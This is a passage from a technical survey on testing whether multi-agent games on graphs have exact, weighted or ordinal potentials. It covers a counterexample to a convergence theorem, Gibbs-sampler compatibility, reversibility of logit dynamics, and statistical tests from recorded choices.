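| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the matching game, when agent 2 switches to 1, it gains 1 for each neighbour that plays 1 and loses 1 for each that plays 0. Agents 1 and 3 respond to agent 2 in the same way. The number of links whose ends match is an exact potential for the game.

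In the tool game, agent 2's gain is not the sum of a term for agent 1 and a term for agent 3. If it were, the gains in the top and bottom rows would have the same total as those in the two middle rows, but the totals are 0 and −1. A purchase by agent 1 lowers agent 2's gain by 1 if agent 3 has no tool and doesn't change it if agent 3 has one, because agent 2 has no use for a second tool next door. Rescaling agent 2's payoffs would multiply both totals by the same number, so they would still differ, and the game has no weighted potential either.

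It does have an ordinal potential, which is half the number of buyers, minus the number of links with a buyer at both ends. A purchase raises both this function and the buyer's payoff if no neighbour has bought, and lowers both otherwise.

This ordinal potential is a sum of local terms. Ortiz left open whether every graphical game with an ordinal potential has one of this form. A small change to the example shows that some do not. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each get 1 for playing 1 and 0 for playing 0. Agent 2 gets 1 if it plays 1 when its neighbours differ or 0 when they agree, and gets 0 otherwise. Agents 1 and 3 never gain by switching back to 0, so no improvement path can cycle. Since no agent is ever indifferent either, an ordinal potential exists. When agent 2 switches from 0 to 1, this potential must fall in the two rows where the neighbours agree and rise in the two where they differ.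 In a sum with one term per link, the changes would have the same total in both pairs of rows, so this potential cannot be such a sum. An observer who finds that an agent on a tree, ring or grid responds to its neighbours jointly can therefore rule out an exact or weighted potential, but not an ordinal one.

### Unequal sensitivities

*Separable Games* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) describes a game in which the existence of an exact potential depends only on the shape of the graph. Each agent gets 1 if it matches all its neighbours and 0 otherwise. The game has an exact potential on a ring but not on a line.

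On the line, the sensitivities fail to match only at the ends. An agent with two neighbours has a sensitivity of 1 to each of them, whereas an end agent has a sensitivity of 2 to its only neighbour. Halving the end agents' payoffs makes the sensitivities match on every link, so the line game has a weighted potential. As with the tripled payoffs earlier, an observer who doesn't know each agent's β could not tell this game from one with an exact potential.

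More generally, suppose each agent has two actions and its gains already split into one term per neighbour. On a tree, we can fix unequal sensitivities by rescaling one agent after another, as long as the two sensitivities on each link have the same sign or are both zero. On a ring, this may fail at the link that closes the loop. For each link, we can divide one agent's sensitivity by that of the next agent round the ring. A weighted potential also requires these ratios to multiply to 1.

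### What the graph gives an observer

Knowing the graph reduces how much an observer has to estimate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that describing a game with n agents, each with m actions and at most d neighbours, takes about n·m^(d+1) payoff entries, compared with n·m^n without a graph. The table below counts the independent numbers that determine every agent's gains when each agent has two actions.

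| What the observer assumes | 3 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 5,120 | 10,485,760 |
| An exact potential | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| The agents form a line | 8 | 36 | 76 |
| A line and an exact potential | 5 | 19 | 39 |

The difference between the last two rows is the number of separate equations that the gains must satisfy, which is 37 for twenty agents in a line. Eighteen of them require the gains of the inner agents to split into one term per neighbour, and the other nineteen require equal sensitivities on each link, and data could violate any of the 37.

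Each equation is also local, so to check whether agent 2's gains split, the observer needs to see its choices against only four combinations of its neighbours' actions, whatever the other seventeen agents do. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) similarly finds that when payoffs are pairwise and neighbours are few, the number of observations needed to recover a game with approximately the same equilibria grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

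Local potentials also limit how many times an agent can change its action. Babichenko and Tamuz consider a square grid in which two linked agents each earn one unit either for matching or for differing, depending on the link. Along any improvement path, no agent changes its action more than about 1,800 times, however large the grid is. An agent that made more improving changes than that could not be playing such a game. The limit depends on the grid having relatively few agents at each distance from any given agent. On a binary tree, where the number of agents doubles at each level, they construct improvement paths in which the number of times the root agent changes its action grows with the depth of the tree.

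### If the observer has the wrong graph

Observers often have to guess the graph. *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs* (2026) notes that exact network data may be too costly to collect, or unavailable for proprietary or privacy reasons.

Including links that don't exist is safer than leaving out real ones. The true game is still a graphical game on the larger graph, so the decomposition remains valid, but its cliques are larger, so it restricts the data less. In the extreme case, the observer links every agent to every other. Every game fits this complete graph, as Kearns and colleagues point out, and its only maximal clique contains all the agents, so the decomposition adds no restriction.

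Leaving out a real link can lead the observer to reject a potential that exists. Suppose three agents each get 1 if all of them join a project and 0 otherwise. They have the same payoff function, which is itself an exact potential. Agent 2 gains 1 by joining if both others have joined, and 0 in the other three cases. An observer who thinks the agents form a line with agent 2 in the middle would find that these gains don't split into one term that depends on agent 1's choice and another that depends on agent 3's, and would conclude that there is no exact potential. But agents 1 and 3 also affect each other, so all three form a clique and the gains need not split.

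Overlooking a link can also hide a violation. Suppose agents 1 and 3 play matching pennies with each other while both try to match agent 2. The four-cycle test fails for agents 1 and 3, but an observer who thinks they are unlinked has no reason to run it. The observer may also misestimate the other links. If agent 3 usually copies agent 2, the observer may attribute agent 3's influence on agent 1 to agent 2.

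Arditti and colleagues show that in a game with an exact potential, if one agent's action affects another's gains, the second agent's action must also affect the first's. If an agent copies a leader whose gains don't depend on the copier, their game cannot have an exact potential. It may still have an ordinal one, for instance if the leader always prefers the same action.

An observer who finds a violation may still want to know how much of the agents' incentives a potential can explain. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* separates this potential part from a harmonic part, in which gains from deviating circulate. But Arditti and colleagues show that the potential part can have links that the original game lacks. In the tool game on a large enough ring, each agent's gains depend only on its two neighbours, but in the potential part they also depend on the agents two steps away. An observer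 who fits a potential using only the original links would therefore miss part of what a potential can explain.

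## Does convergence of noisy best response prove there is a potential?

Noisy agents never stop changing their actions, so their play can converge only in the sense that its frequencies settle. Ortiz argues that if a certain kind of noisy best response converges in this sense, the agents must be playing a game that has a potential. Earlier work had gone in the other direction, deriving long-run behaviour from a particular game and learning rule. With a result like Ortiz's, an outside observer could infer that a potential exists from settled frequencies, without estimating any payoffs.

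But the theorem is false as stated. In a finite game, the frequencies settle under any rules that give every action a positive probability, whether or not a potential exists. The proof relies on a further property of the agents' rules, and the conclusion holds if we add it as a condition. Ortiz does not appear to have published a correction. A reader can confirm the gap by hand in a game with four combinations of actions.

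### Ortiz's theorem

The agents move one at a time in a fixed order, 1, 2, …, n, and then start again. Each pass is a round. Each agent has a Markov rule, meaning the probabilities of its next action depend only on the other agents' latest actions. The rule is local if it depends only on the latest actions of the agent's neighbours.

A rule is a smooth best response if agent i plays action a with probability proportional to exp(fᵢ(uᵢ(a, s), s)), where fᵢ strictly increases with the payoff. Better actions are then more likely, every action has a positive probability, and the strength of the preference may vary with the other agents' actions. Ortiz also defines a variant in which fᵢ applies to payoff differences, so the probability of a divided by that of b is exp(fᵢ(uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s), s)). Logit response fits both definitions, with fᵢ(u, s) = βᵢ·u.

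Ortiz calls the agents' rules "consistent" if, from every starting point, the share of rounds that end in each combination of actions converges with probability 1 to the same joint distribution P̂.

Theorem 3 in his paper then makes three claims about any graphical game whose agents have consistent, local rules of this kind:

- If the rules are smooth best responses, the game has an ordinal potential that is a sum of local terms.
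- If they are logit responses, the potential is weighted, with weights 1/βᵢ.
- If they belong to the variant, each change in the potential is an increasing function of the moving agent's gain.

### The missing condition

The proof starts from the observation that the agents' play follows the same steps as the Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm for drawing samples from a complicated joint distribution. The sampler redraws one variable at a time from its conditional distribution given all the others.

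Ortiz then takes P̂ to be the Markov random field whose conditional distributions are the agents' rules. By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, log P̂ is a sum of local terms, which we can call Ψ. Since agent i's rule is also its conditional distribution under P̂, comparing two of its actions gives

fᵢ(uᵢ(a, s), s) − fᵢ(uᵢ(b, s), s) = Ψ(a, s) − Ψ(b, s).

The function fᵢ is increasing, so Ψ rises exactly when agent i's payoff rises, which makes it an ordinal potential.

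The argument is sound except for the claim that P̂ has the agents' rules as its conditional distributions. Rules are compatible if some joint distribution has all of them as its conditionals. The rules in a Gibbs sampler are compatible because the statistician derives them from a joint distribution, but agents in a game each have their own rule, and these rules may be incompatible.

Convergence doesn't depend on compatibility. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, prove that any set of positive rules for finitely many discrete variables has a unique stationary distribution when a fixed-order process is recorded once per round. In game terms, every agent might choose any of its actions when its turn comes, so any combination can follow any other within a single round. A finite random process with this property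 always settles to the same long-run frequencies, wherever it starts. (Heckerman and colleagues use "consistent" to mean compatible, whereas Ortiz uses it to mean convergent.)

The section *Definition and Basic Properties* in a journal version of their work calls the process a pseudo-Gibbs sampler when the rules are incompatible. The resulting joint distribution will probably contradict many of the rules that produced it, which the paper describes as "rather disturbing".

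The limit may not even be a Markov random field on the agents' graph. The same section reports an experiment with three variables in a line and randomly chosen rules, in which the middle variable moved last. In every run, the two end variables were dependent given the middle one, although they never responded to each other directly. This happens because the middle variable's latest value depends on both end variables, so once we know it, the value of one end variable gives information about the other. In such cases, Ortiz could not apply the Hammersley-Clifford theorem with the original graph.

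Ortiz's condition therefore excludes no finite game. Agents in any finite game could use logit response, and their play would converge from every starting point. If the theorem were true, every finite game would have an ordinal potential, but we have seen that matching pennies has none.

### Matching pennies as a counterexample

Let agent 1 try to match and agent 2 try to differ, with β = 1. Each agent gains 2 by choosing the action it prefers, so it chooses that action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881.

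Suppose agent 1 moves first in each round. Whatever it plays, agent 2 then chooses the other action with probability 0.881. The two actions are equally frequent in the long run, so the final frequencies are 0.440 for each mismatched pair and 0.060 for each matched pair.

Convergence is quick. Agent 2's action changes from one round to the next with probability 0.881² + 0.119² = 0.790. If agent 2 is initially more likely to play one action than the other, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks to 58% of its size and changes sign each round. After ten rounds, it is below half a percentage point. These rules are therefore consistent in Ortiz's sense.

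But the limit contradicts agent 1's rule, which is to match agent 2's action with probability 88%. Among the rounds that end with agent 2 playing A, agent 1 is also playing A in only 0.060/(0.060 + 0.440) = 12%. The two percentages differ because agent 2 has moved since agent 1 made its choice.

If we carry on with the proof anyway, Ψ = log P̂ is 2 higher at a mismatch than at a match. Up to a constant, this is agent 2's payoff. It rises whenever agent 2 improves its payoff and falls whenever agent 1 improves its own, so it isn't a potential.

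If agent 2 moves first instead, the frequencies swap, and Ψ becomes agent 1's payoff. The agents alternate in both cases, so the same log can yield two opposite "potentials", depending only on where the observer divides the moves into rounds.

Recording every move doesn't solve the problem. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (Takabatake and Akaho, 2026) shows that the overall frequencies under a fixed order are the average of the frequencies recorded after each agent's move. In matching pennies, this average is 0.25 for every combination, the same as the observer would see if both agents chose at random.

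With little noise, convergence can even suggest that the wrong game has a potential. If agents best-respond without noise in matching pennies, the end-of-round record alternates between the two mismatched pairs, and each pair's share approaches one half from every start. In the coordination game, the agents instead settle on agent 2's starting action, so the limit depends on the starting point. Ortiz's definition excludes noise-free agents, but agents with a large β can behave like them for a long time. In the coordination game with β = 10, agent 2's action changes about once every 11,000 rounds. In a shorter record, the coordination game, which has a potential, would appear to fail the convergence test, while matching pennies would appear to pass it.

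### Comparing snapshots after each agent's move

The matching pennies example also suggests a way to repair the theorem. Let agent i's snapshot be the long-run joint distribution of actions recorded just after agent i moves. Agent i has just chosen its action by applying its rule to the others' current actions, so in this snapshot the conditional distribution of agent i's action given the others' actions is always agent i's rule.

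If every agent's snapshot is the same, that distribution has all the rules as its conditionals, so the rules are compatible. Conversely, if the rules are compatible with some joint distribution, applying any one of them leaves that distribution unchanged. Because the long-run frequencies are unique, that distribution is every agent's snapshot. *Pseudo-Gibbs sampler for discrete conditional distributions* (Kuo and Wang, 2017) proves that the snapshots converge for every fixed order, and *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling* (Kuo and Wang, 2024) gives equality of the snapshots as a criterion for compatibility.

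The table compares the snapshots for matching pennies and the coordination game, both with β = 1.

| Combination | Matching pennies, after agent 1 | Matching pennies, after agent 2 | Coordination, after agent 1 | Coordination, after agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays A | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
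| Both play B | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

In the coordination game, a matched pair is e ≈ 2.718 times as frequent as a mismatched pair. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1, which is the difference in potential between the two pairs.

The rest of Ortiz's proof works if we assume compatibility instead of convergence. If smooth best responders have identical snapshots, the logarithm of the shared snapshot is an ordinal potential. If they are logit responders, it is a weighted potential with weights 1/βᵢ. If they also all have the same β, dividing this logarithm by β gives an exact potential. When the rules are also local, each of these potentials is a sum of local terms, by the Hammersley-Clifford theorem.

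Ortiz's Proposition 2 covers the opposite direction and is correct. It shows that if each agent's gain is an increasing function of the change in a potential, and the potential is a sum of local terms, then the agents have local rules whose play converges. The proof builds these rules from the potential, which makes them compatible. The error is the claim that convergence occurs only in games of this class.

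The observer must compare joint frequencies. Kuo and Wang prove that, for a given order of play, each agent's own action frequencies are the same in every snapshot. This is because an agent's action can't change while others are moving, and in the long run its frequencies must return to the same values after each full round. In matching pennies, both agents play A half the time in both snapshots, so the observer can detect that the rules are incompatible only from how often each pair of actions occurs.

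One-way influence makes the agents' rules incompatible. Suppose a leader ignores a follower and tosses a fair coin, while the follower gets 1 for matching the leader and uses logit response with β = 1. Their actions match 73% of the time just after the follower moves, but only 50% of the time just after the leader moves. Heckerman and colleagues prove more generally that if the rules are compatible and one agent's rule depends on another's action, the other agent's rule must also depend on the first agent's action.

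When rules are incompatible, the order of play matters too. *Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017) notes that each order may lead to a different limit, and choosing the next agent at random may lead to yet another. Four agents can play in 24 orders. Starting the same cycle with a different agent only changes which snapshot we record, so the 24 orders form six cycles with four snapshots each. In Kuo and Wang's analysis, all 24 distributions may differ, whereas compatible rules give the same distribution for every order.

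Convergence is no longer automatic when actions are continuous quantities, but it still doesn't prove compatibility. Kuo and Wang take an example from earlier work in which three variables each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around a mean that depends on the other two. The means are

- −(3x₂ + x₃)/2 for variable 1,
- −(x₁ + x₃)/2 for variable 2,
- −(3x₁ + 3x₂)/2 for variable 3.

We can treat the variables as the actions of three logit responders with β = 1, each of which loses half the squared distance between its quantity and its mean. Play converges when the agents move in the order 2, 1, 3, but not in the order 1, 2, 3. Even in the order that converges, the covariance between agents 1 and 2 is −0.34 just after agent 2 moves and −2.06 after either of the other moves. The covariance varies in this way because the mixed derivative with respect to the quantities of agents 1 and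 2 is −1.5 for agent 1's payoff and −0.5 for agent 2's. Since these derivatives differ, the game has no exact potential, even though play converges in one of the two orders.

### Random order and reversibility

If each step selects one agent at random to revise its action, an observer can test for a potential by checking whether the process is reversible. A process is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any combination of actions x to any other combination y as often as it moves from y to x.

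*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, by Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), states that logit play with random selection and a common β is reversible if and only if the game has an exact potential. We can derive this from Kolmogorov's criterion, which requires only the transition probabilities. Under this criterion, a process that can get from any combination to any other is reversible if and only if, around every closed loop of combinations, the product of the step probabilities is the same in both directions.

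Suppose x and y differ only in agent i's action. To move from x to y, the process must select agent i, which must then choose its action in y. In the logit formula, this choice has probability exp(β·uᵢ(y)) divided by a sum over all of agent i's actions. The move back from y to x has the same selection probability and the same sum, because the other agents' actions are the same in both combinations. These parts cancel, leaving

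P(x → y) / P(y → x) = exp(β · [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)]).

When we multiply these ratios around a loop, the exponents add, so the forward product divided by the backward product is exp(β × the sum of the movers' gains). If β is positive, this equals 1 exactly when the gains sum to zero. Reversibility therefore requires the gains to sum to zero around every loop, which is the condition for an exact potential. The selection probabilities cancel as long as they don't depend on the current actions, even if some agents revise more often than others.

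In matching pennies with β = 1, the gains around the loop sum to 8. From each combination, the next step goes forward around the loop with probability 0.440 and backward with probability 0.060, and with probability 0.5 nothing changes. A full forward loop is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the same loop in reverse. In 1,000 steps, play would complete about 95 more forward loops than backward ones. The long-run frequency of every combination is still 0.25, so the evidence against a potential comes from the direction of the moves.

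If the agents have different values of β, each agent's gains in the loop are multiplied by its βᵢ. Reversibility then implies a weighted potential with weights 1/βᵢ. Irreversibility doesn't rule out a weighted potential with other weights. For example, the coordination game with tripled payoffs has a weighted potential, but play is irreversible if both agents have the same β. Play is reversible if agent 1's β is a third of agent 2's.

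The observer also needs to know that the order is random. With a fixed order, even a game with an exact potential can look irreversible in an end-of-round record. Suppose agent 1 moves first in the coordination game with β = 1. In 1,000 rounds, about 72 changes go from both agents playing A to agent 1 playing A and agent 2 playing B, and about 26 go the other way. An observer who mistook this for random-order play would wrongly conclude that the game has no potential. The snapshot comparison works for both fixed and random orders, as long as the log shows which agent moved last, including when that agent kept the same action.

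Real agents' rules may be only approximately compatible. For random-order play, Takabatake and Akaho prove that, for any joint distribution p, the stationary distribution's conditionals are on average no further from p's conditionals than the rules are. Distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. In tests with twelve binary variables and rules learned from data, the bound was close to the actual distance. With 1,000 samples from a model on a four-by-three grid, the distance was 0.0040 and the bound was 0.0053. With 100,000 samples, both were 0.0011.

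The bound applies only to the conditional distributions, so the joint frequencies may still differ a lot. As Takabatake and Akaho note, a small change in the transition probabilities can greatly change the stationary distribution. In the coordination game with β = 10, giving agent 1 an extra 0.2 for playing A changes its choice probabilities by less than 0.03 percentage points but moves the split between the two matched pairs from 50–50 to about 88–12. An observer who wants to know how closely a potential explains behaviour should therefore look at the agents' responses as well as the long-run frequencies.

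### When every agent moves at once

Reversibility is harder to satisfy when agents update simultaneously. In Theorem 4.10, Auletta and colleagues prove that simultaneous logit play with a common β is reversible if and only if the game is a local interaction game. In such a game, agents are nodes in a graph, and each link is a two-agent game with an exact potential. Each agent must play the same action on all its links, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from them.

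The case of two agents who share the payoff Φ shows why these games are reversible. When play goes from combination x to combination y, each agent chooses its new action against the other's old one. The move's probability depends on β · [Φ(y₁, x₂) + Φ(x₁, y₂)] and on a factor set only by the starting combination. Swapping x and y leaves the sum in brackets unchanged. The remaining factors cancel when we compare the two directions around a loop, because each combination is the starting point of one step in either direction. The same argument applies to each link when the potential is a sum of two-agent potentials.

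The converse is harder to prove. Auletta and colleagues first use loops through three combinations to show that reversibility implies that the game passes the four-cycle test and therefore has an exact potential. They then choose a reference combination and subtract two-agent terms from the potential until the remainder is zero wherever at most two agents differ from the reference. Reversibility implies that the remainder is zero everywhere else too, so the original potential is a sum of two-agent terms.

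Play in a game with an exact potential can thus be irreversible when all agents move at the same time. In the earlier project example, three agents each get 1 if all of them join and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, an agent joins with probability 0.731 if both others joined at the previous step, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. Suppose play goes from everyone joining, to only agents 1 and 2 joining, to nobody joining, and back to everyone joining. This loop is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse. An observer who applied the random-order test would conclude that the game has no potential, although all the agents have the same payoff function.

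An observer can learn more from reversible simultaneous play than from reversible one-at-a-time play, because reversibility under simultaneous play shows that the potential contains only two-agent terms. But under simultaneous play, the logarithm of the long-run frequencies is no longer the potential. In the coordination game with simultaneous updating, Auletta and colleagues find that all four combinations are equally frequent, because two mismatched agents often both switch and remain mismatched. With one-at-a-time updating and β = 1, each matched pair is 2.7 times as frequent as each mismatched pair.

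The average number of agents playing A is one under both timetables, so we can't tell from it which timetable the agents are using. According to Auletta and colleagues, the same holds for such averages whenever the agents split into two groups with links only between the groups.

### Ordinal potentials

Ortiz leaves open whether his characterisation extends to every graphical game with an ordinal potential. Under his definition of consistency, the answer is trivial because every finite graphical game has local smooth best responses that converge. The question is more interesting if we require these best-response rules to be compatible.

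Without the locality requirement, the answer is yes. Suppose a finite game has an ordinal potential Φ, and let each agent play action a with probability proportional to exp(Φ(a, s)), where s is the other agents' actions. These rules are compatible because they are the conditionals of a joint distribution proportional to exp(Φ). They are also smooth best responses. For fixed s, Φ ranks agent i's actions in the same order as its payoffs do, with the same ties, so some increasing function fᵢ(·, s) converts the payoffs into Φ. A finite game therefore has an ordinal potential if and only if it has a compatible set of smooth best responses.

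An ordinal potential doesn't guarantee that a game has compatible smooth best responses that are local. The earlier game on a line, whose middle agent prefers 1 only when its neighbours differ, has an ordinal potential but none that is a sum of local terms. By the repaired theorem, compatible local smooth best responses would produce an ordinal potential of that form. Any compatible smooth best responses for this game must therefore make at least one agent respond to someone who doesn't affect its payoff.

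An observer usually cannot choose the agents' rules, and the rules agents use may be incompatible even when an ordinal potential exists. Suppose both agents use logit response with β = 1 in Yildiz's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, where agent 2 gets 2 at mutual defection. Mutual defection then has a frequency of 0.644 just after agent 2 moves and 0.614 just after agent 1 moves. These snapshots differ even though the game has an ordinal potential. So while matching snapshots establish an ordinal potential for smooth best responders, differing snapshots don't rule one out. To rule one out, the observer must examine which actions each agent prefers and find a loop that no ordinal potential allows.

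## How can a potential be tested from a record of choices?

To find a loop that rules out a potential, an observer must use the agents' choices to estimate their gains. This is simplest when payoffs and each agent's β stay fixed and every agent uses memoryless logit response, meaning that its choice probabilities depend only on what the others are doing at that moment. The log should include every choice, including those where an agent reconsidered and kept the same action.

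### From counts to cross-differences

For two agents with actions A and B, the test has four steps.

1. For each agent and each action of the other, count how often the agent chose A and how often it chose B. We can call each of these four situations a cell.
2. In each cell, compute the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the number of Bs divided by the number of As. By An and Du's formula, this estimates β times the agent's gain from switching from A to B.
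3. Take agent 1's log-odds when agent 2 plays B and subtract its log-odds when agent 2 plays A. This is agent 1's cross-difference, which estimates β times its sensitivity to agent 2. Do the same for agent 2.
4. Compare the two cross-differences. The gains around the four-cycle sum to agent 1's sensitivity minus agent 2's, so if both agents have the same β, an exact potential exists if and only if the true cross-differences are equal.

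The standard error of a log-odds is √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two counts. A memoryless agent's choices are independent given the others' actions, so we can add the squared standard errors from different cells.

The table shows a typical record of matching pennies at β = 1, with 100 choices in each cell.

| Cell | Chose A | Chose B | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, when agent 2 plays A | 88 | 12 | −1.99 | 0.31 |
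| Agent 1, when agent 2 plays B | 12 | 88 | +1.99 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2, when agent 1 plays A | 12 | 88 | +1.99 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2, when agent 1 plays B | 88 | 12 | −1.99 | 0.31 |

The cross-differences are +3.98 for agent 1 and −3.98 for agent 2, each with a standard error of 0.44. They differ by 7.97, close to the true four-cycle sum of 8. This difference has a standard error of 0.62, which puts it 13 standard errors from zero, so 400 choices are enough to rule out an exact potential.

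Smaller violations take more data to detect. In Yildiz's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the loop sums to −1. With β = 1 and 100 choices per cell, the standard error is 0.50, so an observer testing at the 5% level would detect the violation only about half the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes about 195 choices per cell. An observer who finds no significant difference should therefore report how large a violation the test could have detected.

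Statisticians use the same comparison to check whether two sets of conditional probabilities are compatible. They work with cross-product ratios, which are the exponentials of cross-differences. *An alternative approach for compatibility of two discrete conditional distributions* (2017) reviews the criteria, starting with necessary and sufficient conditions that Arnold and Press published in 1989.

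The procedure works whether agents update simultaneously or one at a time, as long as the observer matches each choice with the actions the agent was responding to.

### When β is unknown

If each agent may have a different β, the βs alone could explain any positive ratio between two cross-differences. With two agents and two actions each, the observer can then test only whether the signs agree. In matching pennies the signs are opposite, and each cross-difference is nine standard errors from zero, so the game has no weighted potential whatever the agents' βs are. If both cross-differences were clearly positive or both clearly negative, a weighted potential would exist, but the observer couldn't tell whether the potential was exact.

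Yildiz's variant is harder to test. It has no weighted potential because agent 1's sensitivity is exactly zero and agent 2's is not. But a tiny positive sensitivity for agent 1 would allow one, and no finite record is enough to distinguish that from zero. So an observer who doesn't know the βs can never rule out a weighted potential.

Opposite signs don't rule out an ordinal potential. To rule one out, the observer has to look at the signs of the log-odds themselves. In matching pennies, each of the four log-odds is more than six standard errors from zero, and their signs form an improvement cycle, so the game has no ordinal potential either.

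Guessing β is risky. An and Du simulated learning agents and then tried to recover their payoffs with a version of their method that assumed the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong β. This version recovered payoff differences less accurately than the correct version and poorly predicted how the agents would behave if their learning parameters changed.

Games with three or more agents provide more restrictions to test. Each pair of agents has a separate four-cycle for every combination of the other agents' actions. A weighted potential requires the ratio of the pair's cross-differences to be the same in all these four-cycles, except where both cross-differences are zero. The ratios must also be consistent among any three agents. For example, if agent 1's cross-differences are twice agent 2's in four-cycles between agents 1 and 2, and agent 2's are three times agent 3's in four-cycles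 between agents 2 and 3, then agent 1's must be six times agent 3's in four-cycles between agents 1 and 3.

In the tool game on a line, for example, agent 2's sensitivity to agent 1 depends on whether agent 3 has a tool, but agent 1's sensitivity to agent 2 does not, so no choice of βs makes the ratio constant. With β = 1 and 100 choices per cell, the change in agent 2's cross-difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

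*On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) gives the smallest number of equations needed to test for an exact potential, which is (n − 1)kⁿ − nkⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n agents with k actions each. If the βs are unknown, their n − 1 ratios must also be estimated, which normally leaves n − 1 fewer equations for the test.

| Agents with two actions each | Four-cycles | Independent equations, common β | Independent equations, unknown βs |
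|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 11,520 | 4,097 | 4,088 |

### Why settled play carries little information

At β = 5, an agent in matching pennies chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. With 100 choices per cell, there is a 98% chance that neither agent makes a mistake. Every cell then has a count of 100 to 0, so the estimated log-odds are infinite. The observer can conclude with 95% confidence only that each log-odds has a magnitude of at least 3.5, although the true magnitude is 10. Matching the standard error of 0.31 from the earlier table would take about 230,000 choices per cell.

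The sizes of the agents' preferences matter when the directions of those preferences form no cycle, for instance when the observer wants to distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from Yildiz's variant. They hardly matter in matching pennies, because the directions already form a cycle.

Some consistency in the agents' choices helps the observer measure gains. If the observer knows β, a choice is most informative about the size of a gain when the agent picks the better action about 92% of the time. With more noise, the gain affects choices less, and with less noise, mistakes are too rare for the observer to estimate their frequency well. Matching pennies at β = 1 is close to this optimum. At β = 5, the observer needs about 90 times as many choices to measure the gains equally well.

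Low noise also leaves cells empty. In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 5, each agent defects 99.3% of the time, so an observer who wants 100 of an agent's choices against a cooperator needs a record of about 15,000 choices by that agent. Early play provides them much sooner. If the agents start from mutual cooperation, they take about three moves to reach mutual defection, and each makes an average of one choice against a cooperator on the way, so 100 restarts would be enough. Those 100 choices would still include less than one cooperation on average, so the observer could learn which action the agent prefers against a cooperator but not by how much.

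An observer who can intervene can also replace an agent with a script that deliberately plays the rare actions. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, provide some evidence that scripts can stand in for live partners. They had two copies of the small language model GPT-2 exchange text and measured the share of each copy's output that fell in a certain category. When only one copy received the other's messages, its share was 0.21 higher than the sender's at the lower of two noise settings. When the messages came from a recording of a third copy, the gap was 0.22.

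The observer can also add a known bonus to an agent's payoff for the action it rarely chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of 1 for cooperating makes an agent indifferent, so it chooses each action half the time. The bonus that makes the agent indifferent equals its gain from defecting, whatever β is. If the bonus is in the same units as both agents' payoffs, the observer can determine whether a weighted potential is exact.

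### Testing the direction of play

If agents revise one at a time in random order with a common β, their play is reversible only if an exact potential exists. An observer can therefore look for a net flow around loops instead of estimating gains. In matching pennies at β = 1, play crosses each link of the loop forwards 0.110 times per step and backwards 0.015 times, on average. The net flow is about 0.095 per step, which gives the 95 extra forward loops per 1,000 steps mentioned earlier. In the coordination game, the expected difference between forward and backward loops is zero, and about 95% of 1,000-step records would show a difference between −10 and 10.

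The entropy production rate is a common measure of irreversibility, and it is zero for a reversible process. To compute it, we multiply each link's net flow by the logarithm of its forward flow divided by its backward flow, then add up the links. In matching pennies, each of the four links contributes 0.095 × 2, so the rate is 0.76 per step. This equals the net number of loops per step, times β, times the four-cycle sum.

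However, estimates from a finite record are almost never zero. *Free energies and optimal reaction coordinates via entropy production* (2026) simulates continuous motion at equilibrium, where the true rate is zero, and finds positive estimates that shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data. For one-at-a-time play in a game with a potential, the spurious rate is roughly 2L/T, where L is the number of independent loops and T is the number of steps. With two actions each, two agents have one loop, so 100 steps give a spurious rate of about 0.02, far below 0.76. Four agents have 17 loops, so even 1,000 steps give about 0.034.

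The observer therefore needs to know how much entropy production to expect from a reversible process in a record of the same length. *Coarse-graining nonequilibrium diffusions with Markov chains* (2025) shuffles the data to create artificial records and compares their entropy production with the original's. In a game, the observer could instead fit the best exact potential, simulate many records from it, and count how often their entropy production exceeds the observed value. When counts are too small for the usual chi-squared approximation, *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) provides simulation-based tests, including some for reversible processes.

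Small violations take about twice as many steps to detect from irreversibility as from unequal cross-differences. In Yildiz's variant at β = 1, an 80% chance of detection takes about 1,100 steps with cross-differences and 2,150 with net loops. Cross-differences also use the revisions in which an agent keeps its action. Net loops depend only on changes of action, so an observer can count them even if the log leaves out the other revisions. The direction of play also remains visible when noise is low. In matching pennies at β = 5, the net flow rises to 0.125.

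Noisy or incomplete records tend to make irreversible processes look more reversible. *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series* (2026) proves that the entropy production calculated from noisy observations is at most that of the underlying process, and zero if that process is reversible. A positive value in a long enough record is therefore reliable evidence of irreversibility, but a zero may only reflect a poor record. For example, if a log of matching pennies records only whether the two actions match, it has just two states, and *Reversibility Checking for Markov Chains* (2018) notes that a two-state chain always passes Kolmogorov's criterion for reversibility.

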